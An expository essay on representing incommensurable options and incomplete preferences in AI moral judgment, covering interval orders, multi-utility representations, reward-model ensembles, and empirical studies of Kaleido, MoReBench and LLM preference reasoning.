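Now suppose that any weight on kindness from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, with the rest on honesty. A+ has a higher total than A at every one of these weights, and B+ has a higher total than B, so these two comparisons are definite. But at 0.4 both frank answers beat both kind ones, and at 0.6 both kind answers beat both frank ones. The four pairs that match a kind answer with a frank one are therefore unranked, because neither answer wins throughout the range.

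The totals at equal weights preserve both definite comparisons. Mathematicians call a function that does this a Richter–Peleg representation, and *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) studies when one exists. A single number can therefore avoid contradicting any definite judgment. But it also implies comparisons that go beyond those judgments, such as that A and B are equally good and that A+ is better than B. The totals don't show which comparisons were added. A+ beats both A and B by 0.25, although its lead over A holds at every acceptable weight and its lead over B disappears when the weight on kindness falls to 0.47.

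### Ties and error bars

Treating close totals as ties does not solve the problem for the four answers when the weights are equal. Under this rule, one option beats another only if its total is higher by more than some margin t. If t is 0.25 or more, A+ no longer beats A, and if t is smaller, A+ still beats B.

Different totals would not help. Suppose some function V and some margin t reproduced the pattern. Since A+ beats A and B+ beats B,

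V(A+) > V(A) + t and V(B+) > V(B) + t, so V(A+) + V(B+) > V(A) + V(B) + 2t.

But A+ does not beat B, and B+ does not beat A, so

V(A+) ≤ V(B) + t and V(B+) ≤ V(A) + t, so V(A+) + V(B+) ≤ V(A) + V(B) + 2t.

The two conclusions contradict each other.

A margin does better on the small improvement test, which improves only one option. Suppose A totals 5.0, A+ totals 5.6, B totals 5.3, and the margin t is 0.5. Then A+ beats A, but neither beats or loses to B, which is the pattern Raz and Chang describe. So a system could pass the usual test with only one score per option and a limit on how finely it distinguishes scores. Ruling this out requires improving both options. Benavoli and colleagues make the same distinction, between options that a person cannot tell apart because their scores are too close and options that are incomparable because the person judges them by more than one score. They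 count only the second kind as proper incomparability.

A more flexible fix gives each option x its own error bar, from low(x) to high(x), and counts x as better than y only if x's entire bar lies above y's. If each bar in the example runs from the option's lowest total to its highest, A's bar runs from 5.0 to 6.0, A+'s from 5.2 to 6.3, B's from 5.2 to 5.8 and B+'s from 5.4 to 6.1. All four bars overlap, so this method ranks no option above another, not even A+ above A.

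No other choice of bars works either. If A+ beats A and B+ beats B, then

low(A+) > high(A) and low(B+) > high(B), so low(A+) + low(B+) > high(A) + high(B).

If A+ does not beat B, and B+ does not beat A, then

low(A+) ≤ high(B) and low(B+) ≤ high(A), so low(A+) + low(B+) ≤ high(A) + high(B).

Again the two conclusions are incompatible. The margin is a special case, since it amounts to giving every option a bar of length t.

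The error bars fail because the totals for A and A+ depend on the same weight and so move together. The weight that gives A its lowest total also gives A+ its lowest, so A+ stays ahead. An error bar shows the range of each total but not this dependence. A range for each *comparison* would show that A+ leads A by between 0.2 and 0.3, while its lead over B runs from −0.6 to +1.1.

Error bars can represent every order except those that contain the four-option pattern. In 1970 the mathematician Peter Fishburn proved a theorem about *interval orders*, the orders that such bars can represent. As *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders* (2017) states it, an order is an interval order if and only if it contains no "2+2", which is two separate chains of two elements each, such as A below A+ and B below B+, with no ranking between the chains. Orders that bars of equal length can represent are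 called semiorders, and *Interval orders, semiorders and ordered groups* (2017) credits Luce with introducing them to mathematical psychology. Semiorders are more restrictive. If A++ beats A+ and A+ beats A, each by more than the margin, then A++ and A are more than two margins apart, so no option B can be within one margin of both.

The pattern does not prove that any options are incommensurable. Suppose the person who could not tell which of two parcels was heavier slipped a coin into each. They would know that each parcel was heavier than before, but still could not rank either version of one parcel against either version of the other. Their judgments form a 2+2 even though the parcels' weights are plain numbers. The pattern does show that one score per parcel, with or without an error bar, cannot represent those judgments.

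### Sets of weights

The example suggests that it is better to keep the whole set of acceptable weights and rank x at least as high as y only if x's total is at least as high as y's at every weight. If the totals are the same at every weight, the options are equal. If x has the higher total at one weight and y at another, they are unranked. This is the unanimity rule of Hájek and Rabinowicz's jury, with each weight corresponding to a juror.

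With two values, the rule only requires checking the weights 0.4 and 0.6. The difference between two totals changes linearly with the weight, so an option that leads at both ends also leads everywhere between them. The resulting ranking is always transitive because the ranking at each weight is. It also passes the small improvement test, because A and B stay unranked after a small improvement but not after a large one. For example, the frank answer would beat A outright if its honesty score rose from 7 to above 9.

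Economists have shown that this method is general. Robert Aumann studied utility theory without completeness in 1962, and Efe Ok, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Özgür Evren later developed *multi-utility* representations. In these, x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in a set gives x at least as high a number as y. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes that this approach characterises transitive preferences that may be incomplete.

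Any transitive preference in which each option is at least as good as itself can be represented by a set of functions, however many pairs of options it leaves unranked. This means that x is at least as good as y exactly when every function scores x at least as high as y. To prove this, we use one function for each option z, which gives an option 1 if it is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 from every function that gives y a 1. Conversely, if x gets a 1 from every function that gives y a 1, then it gets a 1 from the function for y, so x is at least as good as y.

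The functions in this proof need not be weighted sums. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a result for choices between lotteries that is closer to the example. If preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, along with a suitable continuity condition, there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on all of them. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets such an incomplete preference as the comparisons on which a family of complete preferences all agree, and points out that some decision makers really are groups whose members each have their own utility function.

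A group whose members are each undecided needs a larger set of functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that if a group respects its members' unanimous preferences, each function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a further unanimity condition, under which the group has to use every combination of its members' functions. If two guests each had a range of weights for kindness, a planner acting for both could not drop awkward combinations, such as the first guest's highest weight with the second guest's lowest.

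A set of weights does not by itself determine which options a person may choose. Suppose the guest could also give a compromise answer that scores 5.7 for kindness and 4.7 for honesty. Its totals are 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 when the weight on kindness is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The compromise beats A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so neither A nor B beats it at every weight. But at each weight in the range, at least one of them has a higher total than the compromise. Benavoli and colleagues describe two rules for choosing with several utility functions, and the rules give different results here. One rejects an option only if a single other option beats it on every function, so it keeps the compromise. The other keeps only options that score highest on at least one function, so it rejects the compromise.

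Bao and colleagues criticise weighted sums for a similar reason. A system that maximises a weighted sum never selects some options, whatever the weights, even though no other option beats them on every value. The compromise answer is one of these options, yet a guest who wanted to avoid a low score on either value would choose it, because its lower score is 4.7, compared with 3 for A and 4 for B.

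Decision analysts can also leave options unranked by using the *outranking* methods that Bernard Roy began to develop in France in the 1960s. An option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, and if it is not so much worse on any other criterion as to trigger a veto. If neither of two options outranks the other, they are incomparable. Suppose kindness and honesty each carry half the weight and an option needs 60 percent to outrank another. A+ is at least as good as A on both values, so it outranks A, and B+ outranks B for the same reason. A kind answer and a frank one are each ahead on only half the weight, so neither outranks the other, and the method reproduces the four-option pattern. But apart from the veto and small allowances for close scores, the result depends only on which option is ahead on each criterion, not on how far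 ahead it is. Outranking can also run in a circle, as majority voting can, so users need a further procedure to reach a recommendation.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not use objectives that rank every outcome. He began from results in population ethics, such as Parfit's, in which several plausible principles together imply a cycle of outcomes where each is better than the last. No transitive ranking can satisfy all of these principles. Eckersley suggested an objective that can treat two outcomes as either equal or incommensurable. He showed that at least two steps of the cycle must be left unranked, because if only one is unranked, transitivity across the other steps still ranks the outcomes at its ends.

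His alternative was to give each pair of outcomes a probability that one is better. For simplicity, he assigned 0.5 to exact equality. But a pair also gets 0.5 when the evidence about it is evenly balanced, so this format loses a distinction that his incomplete objective keeps.

### Why a list of undominated options is not enough

Engineers often avoid choosing weights by using *Pareto optimisation*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The method discards dominated options and returns the rest. In the wedding example, A+ dominates A and B+ dominates B, so the method returns A+ and B+.

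Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that checking whether one option dominates another on a list of scores does not identify hard choices. A consumer choosing between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges might be indifferent between the bundles or find them incommensurable, and in both cases neither bundle dominates. The check also fails to separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust does not dominate having a piece of cake, because only the cake provides the pleasure of eating it, but nobody would find that choice hard.

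The same thing happens with the wedding answers, where the list is A+ and B+ in all three of the following cases. If 0.5 is the only acceptable weight, A+ and B+ are exactly equal at 5.75. If 0.7 is the only acceptable weight, A+ is much better, at 6.85 against 5.05. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable, the two are unranked.

Dominance is the unanimity rule applied to all weights from 0 to 1. The cake gets onto the list of undominated options because that range includes weights that ignore one of the values. A scored verdict is the same rule applied to a single weight. To find the hard choices, a system needs a set of weights larger than a single weight but smaller than the full range, and the list of undominated options contains no information about which set is right.

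Wang objects that once an optimising system has listed the undominated options, no later step can determine whether they are equal, unranked or clearly ordered. He calls this the Identification Problem. He accepts that the list itself is not meant to select an option. In one of his examples, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States, discarded the dominated ones and left policymakers to choose among the rest, which traded total deaths against regional equality. A later step can be a weighted sum, as when a self-driving car picks its path by minimising a combination of objectives such as safety, comfort and progress. Engineers adjust the weights using test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment about risk. Wang also rejects the entropy of a system's output as a signal that options are unranked, because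 equality and uncertainty can raise it too.

Wang thinks this matters for three reasons. Most theories that recognise several values do not supply one correct set of weights, so designers cannot align a system with such a theory by choosing weights. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard, much as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy. Finally, systems that learn from people's choices may learn the wrong thing, because the record of a choice does not show how the person made it. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking it over.

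The point about distrust seems the weakest. Wang himself notes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without asking whether it finds any of them hard. The point about learning is stronger, and Benavoli and colleagues work it out mathematically. They model a person who judges options by two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. A system that fits a single score would treat this person's varying choices as errors by someone with one stable score.

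Suppose the guest's weight on kindness is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 each time. The guest then picks A+ over B about 65 percent of the time and A+ over A every time. With equal weights, the totals differ by 0.25 in both comparisons, so a model with one score and a constant level of error would predict the same frequency for both. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the apparent error depends on how strongly the two values conflict, and it is 17 times as large for A+ against B as for A+ against A. Developers usually collect preference data for training language models by making people pick one of two responses, and Benavoli and colleagues conclude that this procedure is flawed from the start.

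Data on repeated choices could therefore show that one score with constant error is the wrong model but, as Wang emphasises, could not show that the options are incommensurable. This is because a guest who believed in one correct weight, but whose best guess of it changed from day to day, would choose with the same frequencies.

### Wang's ensemble

Wang's solution borrows from Hájek and Rabinowicz. He imagines an agent with several reward models that are largely alike, each with its own exact weights. If the same option scores highest on every model, the agent prefers it. If the options score equally on every model, the agent is indifferent. If the models conflict, the choice is hard. Two reward models would be enough in the simplest case, and the models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the right result for all four wedding answers.

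He presents this as a conceptual exploration and does not test it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model, and he argues that an agent that could identify a hard choice would still have no known way to resolve it as people do. In a working system, the reason the models disagree would also matter. If several reward models trained on the same data differed only because of random variation in training, their disagreement would measure error, not the range of acceptable weights, and the agent would report hard choices where there are none.

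Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, a family of methods that also use a range of weights. Those methods assume that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while the ensemble allows that there may be no correct set. Their results also differ. A robust method typically selects the option whose lowest total is highest. The lowest totals for A, A+, B and B+ are 5.0, 5.2, 5.2 and 5.4, so it would select B+ and rank A+ and B as equal. Because it reduces each option's range of totals to one number, it ranks the options in every pair as better, worse or equal.

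The ensemble can miss cases where two options are equally good. If two options have the same total at both 0.4 and 0.6, they must have the same kindness score and the same honesty score, so with two values the ensemble finds options equal only when both scores match. Someone might be indifferent between the two bundles of fruit because for them an apple is worth one and a half oranges, but unless every reward model used that rate, the ensemble would classify the choice as hard. With more than two values, options with different scores can come out equal, but only if all the models use the same rates of exchange where they matter for that pair.

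### What a range of weights leaves open

A set of weights leaves a gap in the ranking without showing what the gap means. In the example, A's lead over B runs from −0.8 to +0.8. Rabinowicz, Broome and Forrester could all accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the weights are permissible ways of valuing, sharpenings of "better" or candidates for one correct weight. The numbers also don't settle the disagreement between Chang and Raz. Chang might treat the spread as a difference with a size but no direction, while Raz could accept every number in the table and still hold that the answers are incomparable.

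Each exact set of weights ranks every pair of options, so no single juror or reward model can have what Rabinowicz calls a gap, where two options are left unranked. A collection of such models can therefore represent at most seven of his 15 relations, those in which the only permissible attitudes are preferring A, preferring B and being indifferent. It cannot represent a pair of options that nobody may rank.

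The range also has exact edges. If the lower limit on the weight for kindness is 0.47, A+ and B are unranked, but if it is 0.48, A+ beats B. It is hard to believe that 0.47 is an acceptable weight and 0.46 is not. Broome found the same kind of sharp boundary unbelievable in the series of banking jobs. Allowing a range of lower limits would make the edges vague, but that range would have edges too. Still, this false precision is less harmful than that of a single score, because a small change in a single weight can turn "the lie is better" into "the truth is better", while a small change to the edge of a range only turns "better" into "unranked" or back.

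In the example, only the weights vary, and the kindness and honesty scores are still exact numbers. Giving each score a range can bring back the problem with error bars. A+ beats A because it is the same answer with a little more kindness. But if the kindness of A could be anywhere from 7.5 to 8.5, and that of A+ anywhere from 8 to 9, the ranges overlap, and comparing them alone would not show that A+ is better. To preserve that fact, a system would have to record how the scores of the two answers depend on each other, as well as how uncertain each one is.

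## What the numbers behind a moral verdict measure

Replacing one weighting with a range of weightings helps only if the numbers measure how much each consideration should count. That question is separate from whether honesty and kindness share a scale. Kaleido is a good case because Sorensen and colleagues published its training procedure, its accuracy and human ratings of its scores. Their results are from 2023 and cover a small model, so a newer one might do better on the same tests.

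### A probability used as a weight

Sorensen and colleagues taught the model to judge relevance by training it on about 349,000 pairs of a situation and a consideration. In half of the pairs, GPT-4 had written the consideration for that situation, and the correct answer was "yes". In the other half, GPT-4 had written it for a different situation, and the correct answer was "no". For example, a duty to respect others' property is relevant to stealing food for starving children, but punctuality is not relevant to cooking a dinner that only the cook likes.

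The model learned to answer 88.4 percent of new pairs correctly. But the task doesn't measure importance, since a weighty consideration and a trivial one both get a "yes" if GPT-4 listed them. The formula for the verdict uses the relevance score as a weight, even though the developers warn in the *Model Card for Kaleido*, which accompanies the downloadable model, that the score "should not be interpreted as an importance score". They describe it as closer to the probability that GPT-4 would have written this consideration for this situation. They also recommend against using the model to give advice.

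The probability that a consideration is relevant to a decision is different from its importance. Suppose someone is deciding whether to cook a peanut sauce for guests they have never met. The taste of the meal is certainly relevant but matters little. A guest's allergy may not be relevant, but if it is, it matters more than anything else. Scores of 0.98 for taste and 0.30 for the allergy could be accurate as probabilities of relevance but would be terrible as weights.

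In the output that Sorensen and colleagues published for biking to work, all eight relevance scores lie between 0.98 and 1.00. The sum is therefore close to a count of considerations for and against, adjusted for valence. With the other scores fixed, convenience would need a weight of about 7.4 to reverse the verdict, which favours biking. Someone with a two-hour ride might reasonably give it that much weight, but a relevance score is a probability and can't be higher than 1.

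Sorensen and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgments. They collected 18 annotations for each of 700 considerations and correlated the share of people who found a consideration relevant with the model's score. Across five sizes of the model, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures are very unlikely to be due to chance, but even the highest means that the scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in that share. The largest model had the lowest correlation. Sorensen and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect that its scores were overconfident.

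The test may understate how well the scores track relevance, because GPT-4 wrote all 700 considerations for the situations in question. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 90 percent of the time, barely more often than they would by chance. This implies that one answer, presumably "relevant", made up about 94 percent of the total, which left little variation for the scores to predict. A test with more irrelevant considerations might have found a higher correlation, but it still would not have shown that the scores measure importance, because the annotators only marked whether each consideration was relevant.

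### When small changes reverse a verdict

Errors in the weights matter more for some verdicts than for others. The verdict on biking is very stable, but some of Kaleido's lists are more evenly balanced. For the action "to rise against an evil government", the model listed five considerations in support, including justice and freedom, and four against, including stability and loyalty. Sorensen and colleagues published only the labels for this case, so the table assumes that every relevance score starts at 0.9 and every valence is exactly +1 or −1. It shows how the two totals change when the relevance scores move against the action.

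| Relevance scores | Total for biking to work | Total for rising against an evil government |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | +4.6 | +0.9 |
| Supporting scores 0.10 lower, opposing scores raised to 1 | +4.1 | 0 |
| Supporting scores 0.11 lower, opposing scores raised to 1 | +4.0 | −0.05 |

If no relevance score is off by more than 0.1, the total is off by at most 0.1 times the sum of the valences, ignoring their signs. That sum is 6.1 for biking, so the total could be off by at most 0.61, far less than the total of 4.6. For the uprising the sum is 9, so the total could be off by as much as 0.9, which is enough to cancel it.

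The filter that removes irrelevant considerations can magnify a small error. Suppose its threshold is 0.6. If a consideration's relevance falls from 0.61 to 0.59, the program discards it, and its contribution drops from as much as 0.61 to nothing. In the uprising example, losing one supporting consideration would leave four on each side.

Errors in valence can change the total more, because a wrong sign shifts it by up to twice the relevance score. Crowd workers judged 92 percent of the valence labels from the three-billion-parameter model to be correct. If the errors were independent, about half of lists of eight considerations would contain at least one wrong label. In one published output, the model's explanation is that gambling with one's boss may show loyalty, but the label for loyalty is "opposes". One such mistake about the uprising could reverse its five-to-four majority.

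How often this happens depends on how many cases are as closely balanced as the uprising. Researchers could find out by varying the weights across many situations and counting the verdicts that reverse. The published results for Kaleido do not include such a count. Wang notes that much of the engineering research on path planning for self-driving cars examines how sensitive the results are to settings like these weights.

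### Accuracy and the place of zero

Sorensen and colleagues tested the summed verdicts on four collections of moral judgments that they had not trained the model on. The four are ETHICS, Moral Stories, Social Chemistry (everyday social norms) and Social Bias Frames (online posts, some of them hate speech). The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

| | Social Bias Frames | ETHICS | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
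|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido's summed verdicts | 64.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| The same after recalibration | 69.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
| Always giving the most common label | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Delphi, trained on such judgments | 82.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 78.0 |

The sums did much better than always giving the most common label on ETHICS and Moral Stories, but less than two points better on Social Chemistry and Social Bias Frames. Sorensen and colleagues noticed that the frequencies of the verdicts did not match those of the labels, so they fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to translate Kaleido's output into the labels. This raised accuracy by 14.8 points on Social Chemistry and 4.9 on Social Bias Frames, but by less than one point on the other two.

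The two collections with a neutral label gained most. Kaleido's output contained information about the right answer, but the formula put the boundaries between good, neutral and bad in the wrong places. This weakens the convention that zero separates acceptable from unacceptable. If the boundary has to be fitted to each collection, a total of +0.04 for a kind lie may fall on either side of it.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the size of a total means anything, because verdicts of +0.04 and +4.6 count as equally correct if both match the label. The labels are only annotators' judgments, so a match doesn't show that the system weighed the considerations correctly.

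### What a spread-out verdict shows

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of Kaleido's verdict, which is high when the probability is spread over several answers, predicted which cases were ambiguous or controversial. They reasoned that when considerations conflict, people's decisions should vary more, depending on which consideration they put first.

Sorensen and colleagues used two collections. MoralChoice has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones. For Social Chemistry, crowd workers had estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment. The researchers counted a judgment as uncontroversial if the estimate was at least 99 percent and controversial if it was below 50 percent. In both collections, scenarios with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although nobody had trained the model to predict this.

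This counts in favour of the method, since the scores contain a warning that the verdict alone leaves out. But the Social Chemistry test compared only the two extremes, which are easier to tell apart than the cases between them. Sorensen and colleagues also chose the entropy threshold that separated the classes best, which would make the result look better than it is if they chose it on the scenarios used in the test.

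Entropy is also an imperfect measure of conflict between considerations. One way to compute it is to divide the "supports", "opposes" and "either" totals by their sum and treat the results as probabilities. With the scores given earlier for the wedding lie, 0.78 for and 0.78 against, the entropy is about 1.33 bits out of a possible 1.58. For biking it is only slightly lower, at 1.19 bits, even though only convenience clearly opposes biking. Almost a quarter of the total for biking is "either", which raises the entropy. But if every consideration were scored entirely as "either", the entropy would be zero, even though the verdict would depend entirely on the context.

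Wang objects that entropy cannot distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty or equality, and this objection would apply even to a perfect measure of spread. The experiment does not avoid the problem, because its labels record ambiguity and controversy. People may disagree about a case that has a correct answer because some of them have the facts wrong.

Wang also imagines ethicists who agree on all the values and are certain that a particular choice is hard, because they accept several formulas for combining those values. A survey of these ethicists would find no disagreement, even though the options are incommensurable. High entropy is therefore a good reason to distrust an exact verdict, but it doesn't show why the verdict is doubtful.

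### Where people disagree

Newer language models often give one-sided verdicts on cases that divide people. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Because language models train on Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts and kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. The researchers asked ten language models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with people's.

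The GPT models did best among the single models, differing from people by 25 percentage points on average. A panel that combined all the models' answers did slightly better, at 22 points. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. If people split evenly, a gap of 34 points means that a model gives one of the two answers 84 percent of the time. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often settled on one answer in such cases, usually "acceptable".

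They also compared the reasons that people and models gave. They used Kaleido to extract 3,783 different value expressions, which they grouped into 60 values. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, whereas the top ten for people made up 35.2 percent. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. A method that scores only the considerations a model lists would be similarly narrow, giving any value the model leaves out a weight of zero.

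Some of the gap may arise because the commenters read the original posts, while the models saw rewritten versions that may have lost details. The commenters are also not a sample of the general public, and an even split among them does not show that both answers are sound. Still, a model that gives the same answer 84 percent of the time is a poor guide to how divided people are.

Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values that people tend to mention on a given topic and told the models to reason from them. They report that this improved the match with human judgments by 64.3 percent. The method makes a model's answers vary in a way that is closer to how people's vary, but it doesn't show how much any of the values should count.

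### Combining the scores of several models

Another response to one-sided models is to pool their scores. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models rate the moral acceptability of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1, with a separate rating for each of five moral outlooks, including utilitarianism and virtue. Yuan and colleagues chose a continuous scale because a yes-or-no label can't express degrees, and they interpret a rating near 0.5 as ambiguity or moral tension.

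The method assumes that each dilemma has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable. For each model, it estimates the average rating the model gives to dilemmas with each label and how much its ratings vary. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability that each dilemma is acceptable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Models that separate the two labels sharply and consistently have more influence on the result.

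The combined score measures something different from the individual ratings, and it can be close to certainty even when every rating is mild. Suppose eight models each rate acceptable dilemmas around 0.8 and unacceptable ones around 0.2, with a spread of 0.3, and both labels are equally likely at the start. If all eight rate a dilemma at 0.5, the combined probability that it is acceptable is 50 percent. If all eight rate it at 0.55, the probability is about 94 percent, and at 0.6 it is over 99 percent.

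The arithmetic is correct if there is a hidden label and the models err independently. But if the dilemma is a close call, there may be no label to discover, and the 99 percent is extreme false precision. Models trained on similar text may also share their errors, in which case eight ratings provide much less evidence than eight independent ratings would.

Yuan and colleagues say social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. They aim for coherence among models and distinguish plausible minority views from systematic misunderstanding. When a model is far from the consensus on one of the outlooks, they adjust its internal representation of words such as "utilitarianism" to bring the model closer to the consensus. Wang's ensemble, by contrast, needs models that disagree. If some of the disagreement reflects different acceptable weightings, making the models agree removes the evidence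 that the case was hard.

### Points for moral considerations

Some researchers now score how a model reasons, not the action itself. For *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, 53 experts, most with a doctorate, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for "critically detrimental" to +3 for "critically important", with no zero. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the score is a weighted sum divided by the total of the weights.

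Chiu and colleagues wanted the rubrics to reward good reasoning whatever conclusion it reached. To test this, they had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the rubrics don't favor either conclusion, although 30 cases could not rule out a small bias. A high score therefore shows that a response covered the considerations the experts wanted, not that it recommended the better action.

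These weights measure importance, which is an advantage over Kaleido's relevance scores. But the experts chose among ordered labels, and the formula converts those labels to amounts. Suppose one response meets only a "critically important" criterion, worth 3 points, and another meets only two "important" ones, worth 2 points each. The second wins by 4 points to 3. If "critically important" were worth 5 points, the first would win by 5 to 4. The labels give no reason to prefer one set of points to the other.

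The scores also depend on how the experts wrote the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44 percent of the human rubrics did not meet the benchmark's requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to meet it, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average. The responses had not changed, so much of what looked like weak moral reasoning came from the wording of the rubrics.

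Zhu and Lazar then had models write rubrics. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics by three leading models contained 84 to 89 percent of the human experts' content, while the same models' ordinary responses scored 68 to 72 percent. This supports their view that models can identify more relevant considerations than they include in a single answer. But a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, reached 86 percent, ahead of the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84, so the test may be too easy to distinguish good rubrics from mediocre ones.

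In 100 cases chosen to favour the human side, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the experts'. A language model did part of the counting, and a longer list is not necessarily better. Sorensen and colleagues had a similar problem with the data behind Kaleido. Crowd workers who checked the data's quality suggested a missing consideration only 0.35 percent of the time, but about 600 people in a separate survey reported a missing perspective 30 percent of the time, often without saying what it was.

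Two competent authors can therefore produce quite different lists for the same case. In a scored verdict, each extra item adds a term to the sum, so the choice of list can change the answer even if every weight is right.

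## Whether language models notice when options cannot be ranked

A model could list the right considerations for the wedding lie, give each a sensible range of weights, and still pick a winner that those weights do not support. It could also decline to compare options when one is clearly better. An experiment has to check for both mistakes, because a model that never ranked anything would never make the first one.

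Most of the experiments below test something close to incommensurability. In some, a model is asked what another person would prefer when that person's stated preferences leave the answer open. In others, the model chooses for itself, and researchers study the pattern of its choices.

### Bundles that a ranking does not settle

Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models one person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles of items that person would prefer. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

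Suppose someone ranks mango above pear, pear above apple, and apple above fig. It follows that they prefer a mango and an apple to a pear and a fig, because mango beats pear and apple beats fig. But the ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer a mango and a fig to a pear and an apple. If the four fruits are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1 point, the first bundle totals 11 and the second 17. If they are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first totals 11 and the second 5. Both sets of points fit the ranking, so the comparison has the same structure as one between two options that acceptable weightings rank in opposite ways.

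When the ranking determined which bundle was better, the models answered correctly every time, except that GPT-OSS-120B scored 85 percent in one condition. When it did not, they said so in only 0 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether the ranking contained ties or left items out. In 80 to 100 percent of these cases, they chose the bundle with the best single item. They still did so when choosing between one highly ranked item and a bundle of lower-ranked ones, even as that bundle grew to more than 20 items.

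A model that states its assumption before choosing has arguably done nothing wrong, so Hosseini and colleagues rescored the answers, giving credit for stated assumptions. This raised the scores by at most 17 percentage points, because in 70 to 100 percent of cases the models applied the rule without mentioning it. When the models could write and run code, they wrote the same rule into the program, so they got every open bundle question wrong.

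These questions leave out information: the person may have a clear preference between the bundles that their ranking of single fruits does not reveal, and someone could learn it by asking them. Chang's coffee drinker has already tasted both drinks, and no one else could supply a missing preference. Passing this test would show that a model notices missing information, which is a different skill from noticing that two values leave a choice open. The failure still matters for scored verdicts because, like a single weighting, the models took one of several scorings that fit the facts and reported its result as the answer.

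Hosseini and colleagues also mention a 2026 study that comes closer to hard choices, *Who Gets the Kidney?* by John Dickerson and others. They say it found that models do not reproduce the indecision people express about hard moral choices. People can be undecided because they are unsure or because the options seem equal, so this comparison with people's behaviour does not by itself show whether models notice when options cannot be ranked.

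### When the model may decline to answer

The bundle results might reflect only that nobody told the models they could decline. Hosseini and colleagues tested this by adding "if known" to the end of a question, or by making it multiple-choice with the option "there is not enough information to decide". The effect of these changes depended on the task.

In one task the models saw up to 150 statements that a person prefers one item to another, and had to say whether the person prefers item *a* to item *b*. The answer follows if a chain of statements leads from one to the other, and the question is open if no chain does. Without the extra option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never recognised an open question, and never did so with 150 statements. It and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes assumed that the user had made a typing error, or counted how many other items each was preferred to. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B,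 by contrast, stopped searching too early and reported that there was no answer when a chain existed.

With the multiple-choice option, all four models were nearly perfect on the open questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began choosing "not enough information" on questions that had an answer. A test with only open questions would have shown only the improvement.

Whether a model expresses uncertainty about ties can depend on which answers it is allowed to give. Suppose a person's third, fourth and fifth choices are tied, and the question is whether one of them is in the person's top four. When "uncertain" was a permitted answer to questions like this, GPT-5.2 chose it 63 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When the models instead had to list the top items and then answer yes or no, almost all of the "uncertain" answers became "yes", so this version alone would make GPT-5.2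 appear to have a settled view.

The same trade-off appeared in problems about matching people to partners or goods, where a solution of the required kind sometimes does not exist. When the instructions allowed an empty answer, the models detected more of the impossible problems but also declared more of the solvable ones impossible. Neither including examples in the prompt nor telling the models not to make assumptions reliably improved this trade-off.

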